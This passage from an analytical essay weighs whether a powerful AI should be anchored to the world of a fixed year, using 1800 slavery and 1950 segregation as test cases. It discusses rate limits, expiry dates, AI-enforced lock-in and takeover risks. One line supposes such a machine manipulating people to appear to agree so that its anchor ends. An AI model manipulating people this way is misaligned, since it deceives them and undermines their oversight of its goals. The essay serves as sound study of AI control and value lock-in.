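The critics of anchoring can then object that the machine would have stopped people from repairing their institutions, which is as serious as the objection they can't make, that it would have kept people from seeing the truth. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to keep adapting to feedback as norms change. They also want many overlapping authorities to share power, so that no one group or AI can dominate the rest. An optimizer strong enough to hold the whole world near 1800, or any other year, would violate both principles. They add in their forum replies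 that norms and institutions help cause people's values. If so, a machine that froze the institutions of 1800 would also have tended to preserve the values that made those institutions seem acceptable.

The pragmatist view has more trouble explaining why slavery was worse than the conflict needed to end it. Leibo and colleagues mainly want to keep conflict from escalating. In the 1830s many Americans thought the abolitionists were the ones endangering the peace, and the House's gag rule was partly an attempt to contain a conflict. Leibo and colleagues cite the federal enforcement of desegregation after *Brown* as an example of force upholding a law that people dislike. But southern states had used force to uphold segregation too. One reader on the forum wrote that some practices are simply atrocities, and that we should push back against a community that treasures them, not compromise with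 it.

Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist. They argue that every society, whatever its norms, needs sound ways of learning, adapting and settling conflicts. They also allow for firm condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, on the ground that it protects coexistence. The requirement for sound ways of settling conflicts could give them a case against slavery if it rules out any that exclude people whose lives they control, as Congress excluded enslaved people in 1800.

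#### A standard that already existed

The Black Americans who rebelled, fled or petitioned in and before 1800 already judged slavery much as we do, though people with power came to agree only later. Condemning the slavery of 1800 therefore doesn't require judging it by later standards.

This helps the critics whether moral progress is discovery, consistency or mending, because the builders of 1800 could have found the standard without seeing into the future, by asking the people they were about to leave out. But the reply works only for wrongs whose victims can protest. Someone who thinks we are gravely wronging beings that cannot speak for themselves needs another argument.

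### What an unanchored AI would have done

So far, the comparison has been between an anchored AI and actual history, in which nobody had a powerful AI. Engineers who could build an anchored optimizer in 1800 could also have built one without the anchor, and somebody would have wanted it. Napoleon had just taken power in France, Britain was at war with him, and American planters were looking west for new cotton land.

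Without a penalty on change, the machine would have pursued the aims of whoever held it. The plantation machine described earlier had no anchor, and it blocked abolition because slavery was profitable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that unless humanity takes time to refine its values after developing strong AI, the AI may amplify whatever value systems are "lying around". It also proposes AI systems that do moral philosophy, to help people find their mistakes sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that people could use AI for surveillance and censorship and so concentrate power irreversibly.

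An unanchored AI controlled by planters might have spread slavery across the continent much faster than it actually spread. Compared with that, an AI that held the number of enslaved Americans at its 1800 level would have protected many people, though not those already enslaved.

#### When the anchor is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let 100 be the value of a world in which reform, medicine and incomes advance as they actually did, and 0 the value of a world that an AI has destroyed. An unanchored AI has a probability p of causing such a catastrophe, and otherwise leaves a world of value U. An anchored AI has a probability q of causing one, and otherwise leaves a world of value A. The anchor is worth its cost when

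(1 − q)·A > (1 − p)·U

The numbers in the table are invented. A permanent anchor on 1800 gets a low value of 40 because it keeps slavery and high child mortality. An unanchored AI whose owners defend slavery gets 50, because medicine and incomes still improve.

| AI switched on in 1800 | Chance of catastrophe | Value otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored, owners leave reformers alone | 30% | 100 | 70 |
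| Unanchored, owners defend slavery | 30% | 50 | 35 |
| Fixed baseline, kept forever | 5% | 40 | 38 |
| Inaction baseline | 10% | 95 | 85.5 |

The fixed anchor does much worse than an unanchored AI whose owners leave reformers alone, and slightly better than one whose owners defend slavery. Critics who compare the anchor with actual history assume the first kind of owner. If owners would leave reformers alone, the fixed anchor is the better choice only when the unanchored AI's risk of catastrophe is above 62%. If they would defend slavery, a risk of 30% is enough, because the reforms the anchor blocks would have failed even without it.

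If the risk of catastrophe is 30%, even an anchor that removed all of it would justify losing at most 30% of the world's value. The limit is higher if some catastrophes are worse than extinction, as a worldwide slave empire that nobody could overthrow might be. If a catastrophe counts as −100 instead of 0, the expected value of the unanchored AI with tolerant owners falls from 70 to 40, while that of the fixed anchor falls only from 38 to 33.

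The inaction baseline does best in the table because it restrains the AI without restraining reformers. Its risk is higher than the fixed anchor's because other people can still change the world in ways that create conditions where nobody has checked the AI's goal. With these numbers, the danger of an unanchored AI is a good reason to penalize what the AI does, but a poor reason to keep the world as it was in a particular year.

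The fixed anchor may not be low-risk. A machine that opposes everyone else's changes has far more occasions to use force than one that only carries out its own tasks. A badly chosen measure, such as one that counts killing enslaved people the same as freeing them, could also make q as large as p, and the anchor would then have a drawback and no benefit.

#### How long the anchor lasts, and who pays

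The value of 40 is for an anchor that never ends. If humanity instead has 10,000 years ahead of it and the anchor holds for the first hundred, the anchor lowers the value by 60 points in only 1% of those years, so A rises to 99.4 and the expected value to about 94.

This result depends on people using the century to learn how to build a safe AI. If they learn nothing and then switch on an unanchored AI that still carries a 30% risk, the expected value is about 66, even with tolerant owners. Switching it on at the start would have been better, with an expected value of 70.

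The calculation also leaves out who is harmed and who benefits. A century under the anchor lowers the total by only 0.6 points out of 100, but much of the harm would fall on the people enslaved during that century, and most of the benefit would go to people born long afterward. Many moral views forbid imposing such a sacrifice on people who have not agreed to it. A planter in 1800 could have sincerely used the same arithmetic to argue for keeping slavery a little longer.

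### Survival first

Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the worry that aligning AI with current values would perpetuate present moral failures. They agree that there are many such failures, and they too use the example of an AI built by the ancient Greeks. But they think people should still develop ways to control AI, because for the future to have any value, "life needs to exist in the first place". In their view, people can be unsure which ethics to give an AI and still be sure that they should make it safe.

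This is a good answer to anyone who would give up control of AI for fear of preserving the present, because people who keep control, unlike people who are extinct, can correct their mistakes later. It is a weaker argument for a fixed anchor, because that safety measure would itself block the correction. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. There is a strong case that a world that kept slavery forever would be such a dystopia, so the priority of survival does not show that people should accept it.

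Their case for caution has a similar limit. Some advocates of rapid AI development argue that every year of delay puts another galaxy beyond humanity's reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that extinction could put the whole cosmos out of reach, so people should develop AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. This justifies waiting while the danger lasts, but not forever, because a permanent anchor would give up the galaxies too.

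Hendrycks and colleagues want people to change an AI's goals as they identify moral mistakes, not keep it tied to the values of the present. They also warn that letting the goals drift unintentionally would be a serious error. *ProgressGym* turns part of this into tests of whether an AI can follow changing human values, predict how they will change, and manage how human and AI values influence each other.

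To handle disagreement, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could imitate a parliament with representatives for different stakeholders and moral views. But somebody has to decide who gets a seat. People building an AI in 1800 could have given seats to planters, merchants, bishops and Quakers, but none to enslaved people, and believed that they had represented every reasonable opinion.

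## Whether the present differs from 1800 and 1950

The historical argument against anchoring on the present rests on the premise that people today are about as likely to be gravely wrong as people in 1800 or 1950 were. Defenders of anchoring can point out that far more people can now vote and protest, some of the worst practices of those years are now illegal, and more people agree on basic rights. They can also argue that AI could change the world so much, and so permanently, that caution matters more now even if our values are no better than our ancestors' were.

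### More people can speak for themselves

The builders of an AI in 1800 could have consulted every voter in the United States without hearing from an enslaved person. Today no country's law lets one person own another, women can vote almost everywhere that men can, and by one count more than half of the world's people live in democracies. When a law wrongs people who can vote, strike and publish, everyone else is likely to hear about it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse credit much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty to groups that spoke up for themselves.

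But some victims cannot speak up. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which can't organize or strike. Developers may one day create digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own, and could design them never to complain about servitude, or even to enjoy it. People who don't exist yet can't object to what we do now. Many living people also have little say. The Taliban closed secondary schools to Afghan girls in 2021, and a rich country's immigration law mostly affects people who can't vote there.

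If societies correct wrongs mainly when the victims protest, the remaining wrongs will mostly have victims who can't. In this respect the present is harder to judge than 1800. Someone building an AI in 1800 could have asked enslaved people about their treatment. Today we can't ask hens about theirs, and an AI system's statement that it is content proves nothing if its developers trained it to say so. The spread of the vote makes the present a much better anchor date than 1800 for most humans, but it offers no reassurance about animals, future people or AI systems.

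### The worst practices of 1800 are gone

An AI anchored on the present would protect the abolition of slavery, women's right to vote and the end of legal segregation. If each generation removes a few errors from a fixed list, later anchor dates are safer.

New practices, however, add new errors to the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. An AI anchored on the world of today would defend factory farming, though one anchored on the world of 1900 would have resisted its rise.

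#### Evan Williams's two arguments

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing a grave wrong without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as large-scale wrongdoing that does harm closer to death or slavery than to an insult, and for which many members of society share the blame. Williams asks activists to imagine that all their causes have triumphed, and argues that a catastrophe would probably still be going on.

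One inductive argument starts from the fact that nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely approved of. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they kept slavery and crucifixion. Williams thinks that we, like them, know how far we have come but not how far we still have to go. If some generation is the first to get everything right, its parents will probably have got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

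The record is good evidence that a whole society can miss a grave wrong, but weaker evidence about how many wrongs remain. Past societies mostly made the same few errors, such as slavery and the subjection of women, so hundreds of societies are not hundreds of separate tests. On the other hand, we recognize the old errors largely because people corrected them, so their disappearance does not show that no others remain.

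Williams's other argument is disjunctive, which means that it adds up many separate ways of going wrong. A society could be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, how to share wealth, how to punish, which distant misfortunes it must relieve, or what it owes to future generations. Someone who is 95% sure that each of 15 practices is acceptable should be only 46% sure that all of them are, if the judgments are independent. With 20 practices, the chance that at least one is a catastrophe is

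1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%.

The judgments are probably not independent. Williams notes that some errors exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same crime both too harshly and too leniently, and that this raises the chance of at least one error. Other errors would tend to occur together, which lowers that chance. For example, farming, fishing and animal experiments might all be wrong because animals matter more than most people think. The table keeps the chance of each error at 5% and changes only how the errors are related.

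| Relation between the 20 possible errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Ten pairs of opposites, with at most one error in each pair | 65% |
| Independent | 64% |
| Even odds that every error has a 1% chance or that every error has a 9% chance | 52% |
| A 10% chance that our moral thinking is so poor that each error has a 50% chance, and otherwise no errors | 10% |
| All present or all absent together | 5% |

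Opposite errors hardly raise the total, but a strong common cause lowers it a great deal. Williams names one possible common cause: moral non-realism, the view that there are no moral facts beyond what people believe. If that view is correct, every item comes off the list. Someone who gives non-realism a 50% chance, and each independent error a 5% chance if non-realism is false, should put the total at 32%. But non-realists can still fear, as MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, that the world will go against the values they would hold after careful reflection.

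The 5% figure is also only an illustration. If 20 possible errors are independent and each has a 1% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 18%. Williams suspects that a full list would have far more than 15 items and that some deserve much more than 5%. But anyone could raise the overall chance by splitting one worry about farm animals into separate worries about pigs, hens and cows and treating the three as independent.

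The argument shows that being confident in each present practice is a poor reason to be confident in all of them together, and an AI anchored on the present would preserve them all. It doesn't establish that a catastrophe is more likely than not, but even a 10% chance is serious when Williams has in mind something like a million victims a year.

#### Factory farming

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. If they are right, the fall in child mortality and poverty since 1800 may not have made the world better overall. The case against a fixed anchor on 1800 would then be much weaker, because that anchor would have prevented factory farms as well as vaccines.

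This conclusion can hold even if an animal matters far less than a person. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness. The 100 million pigs killed each year in the United States would then count for as much as a million people. The 70 billion land animals killed worldwide would also count for as much as a million people if each had only one seventy-thousandth of a person's moral weight.

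Many people reject this arithmetic. Some doubt that chickens have experiences that matter, and others deny that many small wrongs add up to an enormous one. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that morality consists of rules rational agents could agree on, and that animals have no direct claims under them because they are not rational agents. Farmers can add that most of these animals would never have lived without the industry, though this is a defense only if the animals' lives are worth living.

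A critic may say that Carruthers's argument resembles those of 1800, since it excludes beings from moral protection because of what they are. An important difference is that enslaved people could reason and make agreements, but the law refused to recognize them. Still, a builder in 1800 could also have given reasons for leaving people out, and being confident in those reasons would not have made them good.

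#### Global poverty

Almost everyone agrees that extreme poverty is bad, but people disagree about who is to blame for it. Under 10% of people now live in extreme poverty, but that is still hundreds of millions. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the deaths of children from easily preventable diseases as a moral catastrophe by the standards of anyone who cares equally about people in all countries.

Others hold that failing to help is much less serious than doing harm. The economist Angus Deaton has argued that large amounts of foreign aid can damage poor countries by making their governments less dependent on their own citizens. By Williams's definition, poverty is a moral catastrophe only if wrongdoers are responsible for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a looser definition that includes any large enough loss of value, regardless of who is responsible.

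An anchored AI would make this dispute less important. If its baseline included incomes, it would have a reason to keep poverty at its present level. Even if people are not to blame for failing to relieve poverty, they would certainly be to blame for building an AI that stopped others from escaping it.

#### Other candidates

People with different moral views would add different practices to the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions a year, and environmentalists see one in climate change and the loss of species. Williams estimates that at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the rate of countries such as Canada or Britain.

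Both opponents and supporters of abortion rights have a reason to fear an AI permanently anchored on the present. Abortion is legal in some places and illegal in others, so an AI that followed each place's current laws would defend a grave wrong somewhere, whichever side is right.

### Wider agreement on basic rights

In 1800, legislators openly debated whether one person could own another. Hardly anyone defends slavery now, which suggests that the settled range, the moral questions on which people mostly agree, has grown. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since 1981. As societies industrialize and then move into knowledge work, their values tend to shift from traditional to secular, and from survival toward self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

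These trends show that views have been converging, but they don't show that views have stopped changing. Few white Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1958, and Americans' approval is now nearly unanimous. A defender of anchoring can cite that approval as evidence of agreement, but the same polls also show how far moral opinion can move in about 60 years.

Governments have also withdrawn rights that looked secure. German Jews had equal rights under national law from 1871, and the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship in 1935. Black men in Louisiana voted in large numbers for about thirty years before the state stopped most of them from voting. The United States ratified the United Nations convention against torture in 1994, and in 2002 its Central Intelligence Agency was waterboarding prisoners. These reversals weaken the claim that agreement is stable, but they are also a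 reason to want an anchor, because an AI anchored to present rights would resist their removal.

#### Why people agree

Agreement is better evidence of truth if people reached it by good reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three other explanations for the spread of liberal values. It may have been a historical accident that might not have happened if Germany had won World War II. Liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that hold them do well economically. Or countries may conform to other countries' values to keep peace and trade. Similarly, in 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

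If industrial conditions support liberal values, AI could undermine those values by making human labor worthless. This gives defenders a new argument for keeping conditions familiar, since our values may not survive without them. But a planter in 1800 could have made the same argument and been right, because the values of a slave society did not last long after slavery ended.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think much of today's agreement depends on our limited power. People who think well-being is pleasant experience and people who think it is getting what you want both approve of health and money, because these help with both. With much greater power, the first group might create lives of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second group would consider nearly worthless.

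Alexander's rail lines divide in the same way beyond the shared track, so this is the original case for anchoring. It supports trusting our judgments about familiar choices more than our judgments about strange ones. It doesn't show that familiar arrangements are good, and people who agree about health and money still disagree about farm animals.

#### Whether people expect their values to change

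We may feel that our values have finally settled, as people seem to at every age. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The psychologists compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life.

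In the part on values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. People expected their values to change less than people ten years older remembered theirs changing. The gap was smaller at older ages but still present among people over 50. Preferences showed the same pattern, but for personality the gap was about the same size at every age. In another experiment, with 170 people, some would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years' time, while others would pay an average of only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years earlier perform in the coming week.

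The gap could come from bad memory instead of bad prediction. Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories and did not measure how much they had really changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked this once, for personality only, against a survey that tested 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. The correlation, which would be 1 if nobody changed, was 0.52 between the survey's two tests, 0.51 between their own participants' current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between current and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the two groups took different tests, and most of the participants in the main studies were women who had joined through the website of a French television show about happiness.

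Another objection is that people who expect to change can still sensibly predict no change. If a man expects his extraversion score to move by 15 points but has no idea in which direction, his best single guess is that it will stay the same. Berreby describes a related point by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can expect to change a lot and still be right not to predict a change in any particular taste, such as food or music. Quoidbach and colleagues partly met this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap was still there, though this version again relied on memory.

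Later researchers measured change as it happened. Harris and Busseri (2019) analyzed three waves of an American survey of life satisfaction and concluded that most people predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, used the same survey to reach the opposite conclusion. They argued that averages hide change because rises in some people's satisfaction cancel out falls in others'. But the prediction objection applies to their comparison, since a person who can't tell which way their satisfaction will move should predict little change. Random error in the ratings would also make the measured change larger than the real change.

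In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, both groups underestimated how much they would change, mainly because they didn't foresee declines. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by an average of 12. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of about 8 points, and their ratings rose by an average of 13. The results for values were similar.

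The illusion may also depend on culture. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that British participants expected less change than they remembered, while Chinese participants expected about as much. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly anything else they were asked about. Records of 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as income or self-esteem, and often more.

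This is moderate evidence that people in Western countries underestimate how much they will change. It is weak evidence about moral progress, because none of these studies asked about practices such as slavery or meat eating, and societies also change when one generation replaces another. But it weakens any defense of anchoring that depends on our sense that we have reached the right values, because people who were about to change felt much the same way.

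### Larger changes that are harder to reverse

A better defense of caution doesn't require our values to be any better than those of 1800. Past reformers mostly made changes that later generations could undo. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and legalized it again in 1933. A powerful AI might make changes that nobody could undo. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* expresses the difference with a formula:

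risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

If people lost control of a strong AI, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit. The formula organizes the factors, though no one can calculate it precisely, and a simple example shows why the last factor matters. A mistaken law that does 10 units of harm a year for 13 years does 130 units of harm. If an AI kept the same mistake in place for 10,000 years, the harm would be 100,000 units. Preventing the mistake would avert about 770 times as much harm in the second case, even though the people who made it were no less wise.

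Settling space could be a mistake of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make other star systems reachable within years or decades, and that the first settlers would take nearly all the resources people will ever have. Allocating those resources first come, first served could leave a tiny group in control of them, while dividing them equally among everyone then alive could give most of them to people who would waste them.

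#### A limit on the scale of change

This argument supports a different design from the one in the thought experiment. If the danger lies in how large and permanent an AI's changes are, builders should penalize the AI for such changes. They have no reason to penalize changes that people make, such as a parliament banning factory farming or a country growing rich. In 1800, this penalty would have restrained the AI but not abolitionists, much as an inaction baseline would.

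The argument also counts against a fixed anchor that nobody can remove. People can now change their laws and their minds. An AI that permanently took this ability away would make one of the largest and least reversible changes in history, even if the anchor was chosen out of caution, to keep the world as it is.

Williams considers a similar caution for humanity itself, in which people do only what survival requires, avoid anything with lasting effects, and even let themselves die out. They would be less likely to commit anything like murder or slavery, but they would fail in every duty to help others, and their children would learn nothing that could help them behave better than their parents. A limit on AI alone doesn't have this drawback as long as people do the learning and reforming. But if AI systems come to do most of a society's research and administration, limiting what they may change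 also limits how the society can change.

#### Good futures that miss most of their value

The harm done by any lasting limit depends on how much better the world could become. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with nature restored and very little animal suffering. They argue that even this world might achieve only a small part of what was possible.

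Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* proposes that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth. Its average score is 0.73, but the product is only 0.03, so one bad mistake removes most of the value. If all five scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected product is also about 0.03.

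The result depends on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, the expected value of a random future would be 0.5. Multiplying makes sense for some combinations, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony. It is less convincing for others, since the happiness of a hundred billion people doesn't obviously lose nearly all its value if their society lacks variety.

MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a future in which people survive to be less than 10% as good as it could feasibly be. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. An anchor that removed every threat to survival would still do more harm than good if it lowered the value of surviving futures from 10% to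 below 8%. These figures are rough. In 2022 MacAskill put the value of surviving futures below 1%, then raised it to between 5% and 10% in response to later arguments. MacAskill also concedes that improving surviving futures may be harder than preventing catastrophes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a society might keep the values of the early twenty-first century and miss the progress that long reflection would bring, or that its values might drift until they are worthless. An anchor reduces the risk of drift but increases the risk of stagnation. A limit on a society's scale also favors some moral views over others. On views that count every flourishing life equally, a perfect society confined to our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, while on some environmental views, settling other galaxies would be a catastrophe.

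It is hard to find a cautious default for the treatment of digital minds. People now own AI systems as they own other software. An AI anchored on present law would defend that ownership even if billions of these systems came to have experiences. If it were anchored instead on the present number of digital minds, it would stop people from creating them. Giving digital minds full rights, including the vote, is not clearly safe either, because they could soon outnumber human voters and take control of society.

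MacAskill's own aim is "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself toward the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. The risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. Builders might want an AI to protect viatopia once society reaches it, but the present does not meet this description, and an AI anchored on the present would resist the changes needed to get there.

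## Anchors that move, expire or can be amended

A defender of anchoring can accept that the present contains grave wrongs and still want an anchor that can change. Builders could limit how fast the world moves away from the baseline, set an end date for the penalty, let people amend the baseline by an agreed procedure, or train the machine to learn how moral views improve. In 1800 or 1950, any of these could have done less damage than a permanent anchor. But each depends on somebody making a good decision about who controls the change or what counts as an improvement.

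### A limit on the speed of change

A rate limit penalizes the machine only for change faster than a set speed. Such a machine would have let slavery end, but slowly. Rate limits are attractive because people can examine each small step before taking the next.

The politician Edmund Burke, best known for opposing the French Revolution, wanted slavery to end in this way. He drafted his *Sketch of the Negro Code* in about 1780, several years before Britain had an organized campaign against the slave trade. Its preamble calls for an end to the trade and to slavery "as soon as the same may be effected without producing great inconveniences". Until then, Parliament would regulate both. Ships could carry at most one adult per ton and a half of capacity. Owners could not separate husbands from wives by selling them, or take an enslaved person's savings.

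The code set strict conditions for freedom. An enslaved man had to be at least 30, have three children born in marriage, and get a certificate of good behavior from a minister. He could then buy his freedom at a price set by two justices of the peace, and his wife's and children's at half their market value. If courts later convicted him twice of offenses such as idleness or drunkenness, officials could sell him back into slavery. The code also let an official buy gifted boys and send them to England for schooling, but only one a year from Jamaica, which had about 250,000 enslaved people.

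Burke explained the plan in a 1792 letter to Henry Dundas, the home secretary. He wrote that slavery had crippled people's minds, so the law had to prepare them for freedom. He also feared that a ban would drive the slave trade underground, where nobody could regulate it. That fear proved mostly wrong in the British Caribbean, where the enslaved population fell after Parliament banned the trade. The argument about preparation left ministers and magistrates to decide when enslaved people were ready to be free.

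In the same letter, Burke wrote that ending the slave trade outright would be better than letting it continue as it was, and that abolition had looked like a fantasy in 1780, so he was not simply looking for a reason to delay. But according to Smith's *Edmund Burke’s Negro Code*, nobody introduced the code in Parliament, and few people saw it in Burke's lifetime.

#### What slower emancipation costs

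The cost of a slow reform can be counted in person-years, where one person-year is one person enslaved for one year. If a plan had freed the 765,000 people enslaved in the British Caribbean in 1800 in equal numbers every year and finished after T years, the average number enslaved during that time would have been half the starting number, so

cost = 765,000 × T / 2

A plan that took 50 years would have cost about 19 million person-years.

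The actual history involved more person-years of slavery. The enslaved population averaged about 725,000 between 1800 and 1830, or 21.8 million person-years. If it then stayed at the 1830 level of 685,000 until apprenticeship ended in 1838, the last eight years add 5.5 million, for a total of about 27 million. A gradual plan that began in 1800 would therefore have meant fewer person-years of slavery than the later but faster emancipation if it had finished within about 71 years. The total counts apprentices as enslaved and leaves out everyone who died on the slave ships.

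The comparison favors Burke much more than it favors a rate limit. Burke wanted the government to push reform forward, whereas a rate limit only sets a maximum speed. If a machine had allowed at most 2% of the number enslaved in 1800, or 15,300 people, to become free each year, it would not have sped up reform before 1833. After Parliament voted for emancipation that year, the machine would have stretched the process over 45 years.

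| Course of events in the British Caribbean | Slavery ends | Person-years of enslavement after 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone freed at once in 1800 | 1800 | None |
| Equal numbers freed each year from 1800 | 1850 | 19 million |
| Actual history | 1838 | 27 million |
| Actual history until 1833, then the rate limit | 1878 | 39 million |

The rate limit adds about 12 million person-years of slavery to what actually happened. If the limit had instead allowed 2% of the people *still* enslaved to be freed each year, slavery would never quite have ended, and 36% of the original number would still have been enslaved after 50 years.

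American school desegregation was at first slower than many rate limits would have allowed. In 1955 the Supreme Court told school districts to proceed "with all deliberate speed", but southern districts moved so slowly that an AI limiting change to two percentage points a year would not have constrained them for the next nine years. It would have begun to hold desegregation back when the federal government started to enforce *Brown*.

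#### A baseline that follows at a distance

Builders could instead let the baseline itself drift toward the present. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, analyze something similar in personal AI assistants. The three work at Google DeepMind. In their model, each person has values V, and the person's assistant keeps an estimate M of those values. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate a little toward what the person now thinks:

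M(t+1) = (1 − λ)·M(t) + λ·V(t)

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns. Because people rely on the assistant, its advice pulls their values back toward M with strength α. Experience pulls them with strength w toward E, the values that work best in current conditions. If E moves at a steady speed v, and people don't influence each other, they end up behind it by

lag = (v / w)·(1 + α/λ)

At the default settings, where w is 0.05 and α and λ are both 0.1, a person's values lag current conditions by 20 steps without an assistant and 40 steps with one. If λ is only 0.01, the lag with an assistant is 220 steps. With this anchor, people's values still change as fast as conditions do, but later.

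The delay becomes a permanent slowdown if institutions also respond to what people think. With κ for how quickly they respond, the speed of the whole society is

speed = v / (1 + (κ/w)·(1 + α/λ))

When κ equals w, a reform that would take 40 years without assistants takes 60 if α equals λ, and 240 if α is ten times λ. These figures follow from the equations, and nobody has measured α or κ in a real population.

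The model also assumes that current conditions determine the best values, E. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claim, and the values that work best may not be morally best. In 1800, the values that worked best for a planter in Jamaica were those of a slaveholder. Their remedy has the same limitation, because the assistant relaxes its pull and learns faster whenever a person's values are far from E. This works in simulations, where E is set in the program, but people in 1800 disagreed about which values were best.

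### An expiry date

Burke's code set a condition for ending slavery but no date. Planters could always have found some great inconvenience in ending it, so the condition might never have been met. A fixed date avoids this problem, and there is a strong reason to build one into an AI.

Human institutions change even when their founders try to prevent it. Leaders die, their successors disagree with them, soldiers refuse orders, and other countries invade. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by advanced AI could avoid most of these causes of change. They mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

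Such systems would not age, and their owners could store copies in many places. Error correction would protect the stored goals from random damage. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million times.

An AI's goals might still shift as it learned new things. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original goals for each important decision, or ask many copies and follow the majority. It could also keep its AI systems away from any argument that might change their values, even if that meant ending philosophical inquiry.

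Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all internal drift. They are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years if it gave up economic growth and new technology. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they assume that somebody first learns to give AI systems the intended goals.

One analysis they cite estimates that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without aging. Death therefore seems to explain less of the instability of past regimes than one might expect, and loss of support probably explains more. But an institution whose soldiers and officials are AI systems with fixed goals would not lose their support either. If such an institution enforces an anchor, its builders have to specify when the anchor expires.

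#### Choosing the date

An AI anchored on 1800 for 30 years would have resisted Britain's ban on the slave trade in 1807 but not the emancipation act of 1833. Each year with slavery at its 1800 level would have added 765,000 person-years of enslavement in the British Caribbean alone. An AI anchored on 1950 for 30 years would have resisted *Brown*, the Civil Rights Act and the Swiss vote for women's suffrage in 1971, while one anchored for ten years would have resisted only *Brown*. A shorter term does less harm to reform but gives people less time to learn how to build a safer AI.

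The anchor's term is meant to let people deliberate before they make changes they can't undo. But if the AI keeps the whole world near its baseline, it also prevents experiments like New Zealand's with women's suffrage, so people have less evidence to consider.

Builders might prefer to end the anchor when deliberation has finished, instead of on a set date. Somebody then has to judge when that is, and the judgment affects the machine's score. If the machine is losing 60 points a year because of a reform it failed to stop, ending the anchor would end that loss, so it has a reason to make people appear to agree. A calendar date is much harder to manipulate.

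People can also turn a temporary anchor into a permanent one by renewing it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group would not need total stability at the start. It could secure its power for a few decades, then use that time to extend its rule to a few hundred years. A careful society that wanted time to reflect might do much the same for better reasons. The safest default is for the anchor to lapse unless people renew it, as the constitutional protection of the American slave trade lapsed in 1808. This default would still need a rule for who can vote on renewal.

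### Who can amend the anchor

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An anchor like this would have let reformers win by persuading enough of the right people, so the outcome would have depended on who those people were and how many had to be persuaded.

Suppose the builders had borrowed the US Constitution's amendment procedure, which requires three quarters of the states to approve. There were 16 states in 1800, so five could block an amendment, and slavery was legal in all eight states south of Pennsylvania. By 1860 there were 15 slave states. If they had stayed united, they could have blocked an amendment until the country had 60 states, and it now has 50. The Thirteenth Amendment passed in 1865 only because the slave states had lost a war.

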